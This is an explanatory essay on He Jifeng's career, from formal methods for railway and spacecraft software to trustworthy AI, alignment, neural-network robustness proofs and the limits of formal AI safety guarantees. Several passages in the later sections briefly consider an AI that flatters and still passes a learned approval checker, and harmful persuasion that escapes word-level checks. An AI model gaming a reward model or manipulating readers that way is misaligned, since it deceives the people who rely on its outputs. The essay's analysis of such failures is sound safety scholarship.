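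Better-documented railway work began in 2012, before the ministry approved the centre, when his team started working with the signalling company CASCO. Xinmin Weekly (2021) reports that the team's technology was used in line 17 of the Shanghai metro and the light railway in Addis Ababa. It calls the Addis Ababa system the first Chinese-developed train control system to go abroad. This work was part of the project that won the 2019 prize. The magazine also reports that more than 50 space missions used the project's technology, and that formal methods cut the testing of satellite control software from one or two months to three to five days. The article is a flattering portrait of the university and does not explain how the saving was measured. It acknowledges that deeper faults, such as those in timing and complex control logic, still occurred in spacecraft software.

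### The national programme

The largest of these efforts was a research plan on the foundations of trustworthy software, which the National Natural Science Foundation of China launched at the end of 2007. The Chinese biography lists He Jifeng as chief scientist of a major plan of the foundation and of projects in two other state programmes, the 973 programme for basic research and the 863 programme for high technology. It does not identify the 973 and 863 projects, so their results are hard to trace.

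The foundation's plan is much better documented. He, Shan and colleagues (2018), in *Review of the achievements of major research plan on "Trustworthy Software"*, count 102 projects over ten years. Researchers were to find ways to measure how trustworthy software is, build and verify it, control it as it changes, and assess the environment it runs in. By 2013 they were to handle core modules of about 10,000 lines in aerospace software and network software of about a million lines in finance and government. ORIENTAIS, at 8,000 lines, is close in size to the aerospace modules.

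The review defines trustworthy software as software whose behaviour and results always match what people expect, and which keeps working when something disturbs it. This is broader than correctness in the Oxford sense, where a program either refines its specification or does not. Researchers in the plan also sought to assess degrees of trustworthiness, based on several kinds of evidence. For spacecraft, they produced a scoring standard so that reviewers could accept software by numerical grades instead of a general verdict.

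For the payment service Alipay, they developed a system that analyses users' behaviour to identify risky transactions, in 65 milliseconds on average. He, Shan and colleagues report that Alipay then lost only 0.9 yuan in every 100,000 to fraud and similar causes. This result is valuable, but it is a measured failure rate, not a proof. The review's judgement that the plan put China among the leaders in the field is not fully independent, because He Jifeng and several co-authors took part in the plan.

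He, Shan and colleagues also asked for longer funding of hard problems, some more than 40 years old, because referees tended to mark down proposals on them for lack of novelty. They recommended a new ten-year plan on the trustworthiness of "intelligent" software. The plan would combine formal methods with methods that learn from data.

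## From trustworthy software to AI safety, 2017 to 2026

In November 2017 He Jifeng proposed "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能) at session S36 of the Xiangshan Science Conferences, a Chinese series of small scientific meetings. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credited him with being the first in China to do so. The white paper came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, and JD Explore Academy, which belongs to the e-commerce company JD.com.

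He Jifeng used "trustworthy (可信) AI" to mean AI whose own technology has qualities that justify trust, such as safety, explainability, fairness and privacy protection. A seller's guarantee or a compensation law may also make people willing to use a system, but neither changes how it behaves. His laboratory and research programmes had 可信 in their names before he applied the word to AI.

The claim that He Jifeng was first applies only to China, and the evidence for it is thin. *可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”* (Wang 2026), an article in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, also dates his proposal to 2017, but it appeared five years after the white paper. The concern was not new either. According to the survey *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, China's national AI plan of July 2017 had already called for careful management of the technology to make it reliable. Researchers abroad had also begun to verify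 neural networks by then. He Jifeng probably applied a name from software research to a concern that officials and other scientists already had. The name soon became common, and the G20 group of large economies endorsed trustworthy AI in June 2019.

### New posts in Shanghai

In 2019 He Jifeng became a distinguished professor at Tongji University's college of transportation engineering in Shanghai. He also founded Huake Zhigu, an AI research institute in the city that, according to Bowen and Zhu, applies AI to large industrial software systems. Press reports in 2026 still called him a lifetime professor of ECNU.

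He Jifeng chairs Shanghai's 人工智能安全专委会, a specialist committee on AI safety, and belongs to the expert committee that advises the city on AI strategy. The 安全 in the first committee's name can mean either "safety" or "security". When DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全 in December 2024, some Western observers thought China had come to share their concerns about AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats this as an example of "imagined convergence". A committee with 安全 in its name might deal with accidents, cyberattacks or harmful content, so He Jifeng's own statements are a better guide to his concerns than his title.

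### Systems that include people

His article *Toward trustworthy human-cyber-physical systems* appeared in *Science* on 1 October 2021, probably in a supplement and not among the research papers. A cyber-physical system uses software to control physical equipment, such as a train's brakes. A human-cyber-physical system also includes the people whose decisions affect the result, such as drivers and dispatchers. The subject connects his earlier work on control software with his later statements about AI, because many such systems now contain components that learned their behaviour from data.

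*Human-cyber-physical systems* (Liu and Wang, 2020) set out the scientific difficulties a year earlier. They include the great variety of the parts, the lack of suitable abstractions for describing them together, and the need to connect black boxes while the system is running. Zhiming Liu had worked with He Jifeng on rCOS, the theory of software components.

The railway from the rCOS example shows why black boxes are a problem. Suppose the railway replaces its record of busy sections with a camera and a neural network that recognises trains. The signal programmer's proof still works, because it uses only the contract for free(s), the method that reports whether section s is free. But the supplier can no longer prove that the camera and network meet the contract, because nobody can write down exactly which images show a train. If a dispatcher can overrule the signals, the proof also needs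 an assumption about what the dispatcher will do when tired.

### Large models and alignment

In September 2023, He Jifeng spoke about large models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a technology event in Shanghai. Xu (2023) reported the speech for the newspaper Wen Hui Bao in *AI不但改变生活，也为科学研究带来更多可能*, and quotes him comparing the situation to living in an early "dark jungle", where risks lie in ambush everywhere and are hard to see.

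Xu paraphrases his reasons. Large models show general abilities and had spread quickly into work and daily life, so they created new privacy problems in both training and use. People might have to choose between their privacy and the service. Because the models generate new text, they could also leak private information in more ways than earlier systems.

His remedy was "large model alignment technology". According to Xu, he defined alignment as meaning that a system's goals agree with human values, that it serves the interests and expectations of its designers, and that it causes no unexpected harm. These requirements can conflict. For example, the designer of a companion chatbot may want users to stay online as long as possible, which may be bad for the users.

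He then compared AI to the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, whose master, a monk, controls him by reciting a spell that tightens a band around his head. He said that alignment was the spell and would ensure that nobody could use the technology just as they pleased. In a famous episode, however, Monkey recognizes a demon disguised as a human and kills it, and the monk punishes him with the spell because he believes the victim was human. People who train an AI by rewarding the answers they like can make a similar mistake when the AI knows more about the subject than they do.

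According to Xu, He Jifeng described two ways of aligning models by reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. In one, people's judgements of the outputs become the rewards. In the other, developers write down explicit principles, and the system itself makes the first ranking of the outputs. He concluded that "human training methods" also have to align with values. Both methods adjust the model until its outputs score well on the cases that come up in training, and neither involves a proof.

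### The forum of October 2026

He Jifeng connected trustworthy software with AI safety at the World Laureates Forum on 30 October 2026. *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026), published by the news app Yangcheng Pai, quotes him as saying, "Artificial intelligence should never be a black box." In the article's paraphrase, he said developers should not pursue performance alone but should also make AI explainable, verifiable and traceable, so that people can find out who is responsible when something goes wrong. He expected misuse to do more damage as AI became more capable.

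The call for formal methods comes from Wang's report of the forum and is also a paraphrase. He wanted trustworthiness built into all of research and development, with formal methods and alignment techniques used to put safety mechanisms in place early, at the stages of "knowledge understanding" and "risk mitigation". The report does not say what anyone would prove at those stages.

Much of his talk was about education. He said people used to learn so that they could produce answers themselves, but basic knowledge now serves as an "internal yardstick" for checking AI's answers. Students without it are easily misled by fluent but faulty output, so he recommended exercises in which teachers plant faults for students to find. According to Yangcheng Pai, he thought AI was good at carrying out tasks but had trouble defining real research problems and detecting hidden flaws, so people should learn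 to define problems, verify what AI produces and make moral judgements.

The three qualities he asked of AI differ in difficulty. An operator can make a system traceable by keeping good logs. Explanation is harder. Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on the automatic verification of systems, told CCTV News in July 2026 that AI was still far from being able to explain its advice clearly. The difficulty of verification depends on which property one wants to verify.

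### Proofs about neural networks

One property that people can prove of a neural network is robustness to small changes. Let f be a network that assigns a label to an input x, such as an image given as a list of numbers. The network is robust at x if every input that differs from x by at most ε in each number gets the same label. This has the form of a Hoare triple:

{every number in z is within ε of the same number in x} y := f(z) {y = f(x)}

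For a small example, take a network that reads a railway signal from the brightness of two spots, a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates:

h = max(0, a − b)  
k = max(0, a + b − 1)  
score = h − k/2

It outputs "stop" if the score is above 0 and "go" otherwise. For a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, h is 0.5 and k is 0.1, so the score is 0.45 and the output is "stop".

Now let ε be 0.1, so that a can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9 and b anything from 0.2 to 0.4. Then h is at least 0.3 and k is at most 0.3, so the score is at least 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. The network therefore outputs "stop" for all of these infinitely many inputs.

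With ε = 0.2 the same method fails, although the network is still robust. The method gives h ≥ 0.1 and k ≤ 0.5, which guarantees only that the score is at least −0.15. It combines the lowest h with the highest k, which cannot occur together because h is lowest when a is small and k is highest when a is large. A more careful proof treats two cases. If a + b is at most 1, then k is 0 and the score, a − b, is at least 0.2. If a + b is more than 1, the score is 0.5a − 1.5b + 0.5, which is at least 0.05. With ε = 0.3 the property is false, because a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 give a score of −0.05, which changes the answer to "go".

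Each "max" can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs rule out most cases without examining them one by one, but the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Researchers have mostly verified image classifiers and small controllers, which are many times smaller than large language models.

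A robustness proof also doesn't show that a network is accurate, since a network that answers "stop" to every image is perfectly robust but useless. The proof assumes that the label at x is correct, and it covers only inputs close to x, so a photograph of the same signal in fog may fall outside it. The proof above uses every number in the network but doesn't explain why bright and dark spots should mean "stop", so a verified network can still be a black box in the sense He Jifeng objects to.

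A statistical guarantee is the practical choice for some properties. At the ChinaSoft conference in 2020, Bai Xue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a method that learns a model of a black-box system from its observed behaviour. It then bounds, with a given confidence and probability of error, how far the real system can stray from the model over a limited time. Simple testing gives a similar guarantee. If a system passes 3,000 tests chosen at random, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs chosen in the same way. This guarantee does not extend to attacks, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random.

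### The missing specification

Suppose someone wants to prove that an AI acts on human values. The corresponding triple would be:

{s is any situation} action := f(s) {the action accords with human values in s}

The robustness property is defined using only numbers and labels, so a verifier can calculate with it. To prove the triple, someone must first replace the English phrase "accords with human values" with a condition that is either true or false in every case. A list of forbidden actions leaves gaps. "Whatever most people would approve of" also leaves cases undecided until someone has chosen which people to ask and how much to tell them first.

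A third option is to train another network to predict human approval and prove that the AI's actions always score well with it. But such a proof shows only that the two networks agree. If the second network mistakenly scores flattery highly, the proof will succeed for an AI that flatters. Refinement has the same limitation, because it carries a requirement faithfully into the code, mistakes included.

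Alignment researchers recognise the gap. In *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, Yi and Xie (2023) called for a unified moral framework for AI, which nobody had yet built. In *Value Compass Leaderboard*, Yi (2025) opened a talk by asking what people are aligning a model with, which might be users' instructions, their preferences or the avoidance of risk. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) names four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Of these, robustness has the clearest mathematical definition and ethicality the least clear.

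Still, some human values have precise versions. One version of privacy is differential privacy, which CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommend. It requires that adding or removing one person's data make no result of training more than, say, 1.1 times as likely. This requirement compares two runs, which the basic notion of refinement cannot do. Differential privacy addresses part of He Jifeng's 2023 worry about leaks from training, but it does not protect a secret that appears in many people's records or one that a user types in later.

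### Proving less than everything

Supporters of formal guarantees can accept all this and still argue that safety does not require a definition of human values. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose combining a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. The specification can be narrow, as long as it rules out the worst outcomes.

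A large neural network can plan the railway's traffic if each of its commands passes through a short program. The program turns a signal green only if the section ahead is free, and then reserves that section. An engineer can prove that the program never admits two trains to one section, whatever commands the network sends, without verifying the network or looking inside it. He Jifeng's methods suit the short program well because it is about the size of the code he worked on for decades.

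The Shanghai AI Laboratory is also pursuing formal methods, which He Jifeng has called for. According to Xinhua Silk Road, a state news service, the laboratory is working on built-in safety based on causal reasoning and formal verification.

The reply is strong for machines with a limited set of commands but weaker for chatbots. A chatbot's words do harm through what a reader goes on to do, so a proof would need a mathematical model of the reader. Checking the words alone could miss harmful persuasion made up of individually harmless sentences. Even on the railway, the guarantee depends on knowing which sections are free. If a camera supplies that information, the problem of recognising trains comes back. A program that keeps every signal red also satisfies the safety requirement, so the engineer needs to add a requirement that trains eventually move.

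### Who defines the problem

He Jifeng said that AI has trouble defining research problems, which is a different ability from solving them. Wang also quotes the mathematician Noga Alon, who said that AI is strong at solving mathematical problems but basically uses existing methods and has not really invented new ones. Wang concludes that AI can search efficiently within a given problem, but that its reliability no longer has a reference point once someone redefines the problem.

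Alon's claim is easier to refute than He Jifeng's remark, because a single new method in an AI-written proof would be enough. An AI solution to a famous problem is only weak evidence against He Jifeng's, because people had posed the problem long before.

His remark is also hard to test. Whoever writes a test for AI has already defined the problem, so a high score shows only that the AI can solve it. Better evidence would be questions that an AI proposed and researchers then found worth studying.

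Machine-checked proofs let people verify the output of AI without following every step, because a proof assistant checks the steps. As with ORIENTAIS, though, people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. If AI makes such proofs easier to produce, a railway could verify far more of its code, and its engineers would spend more of their time deciding what the code should do.
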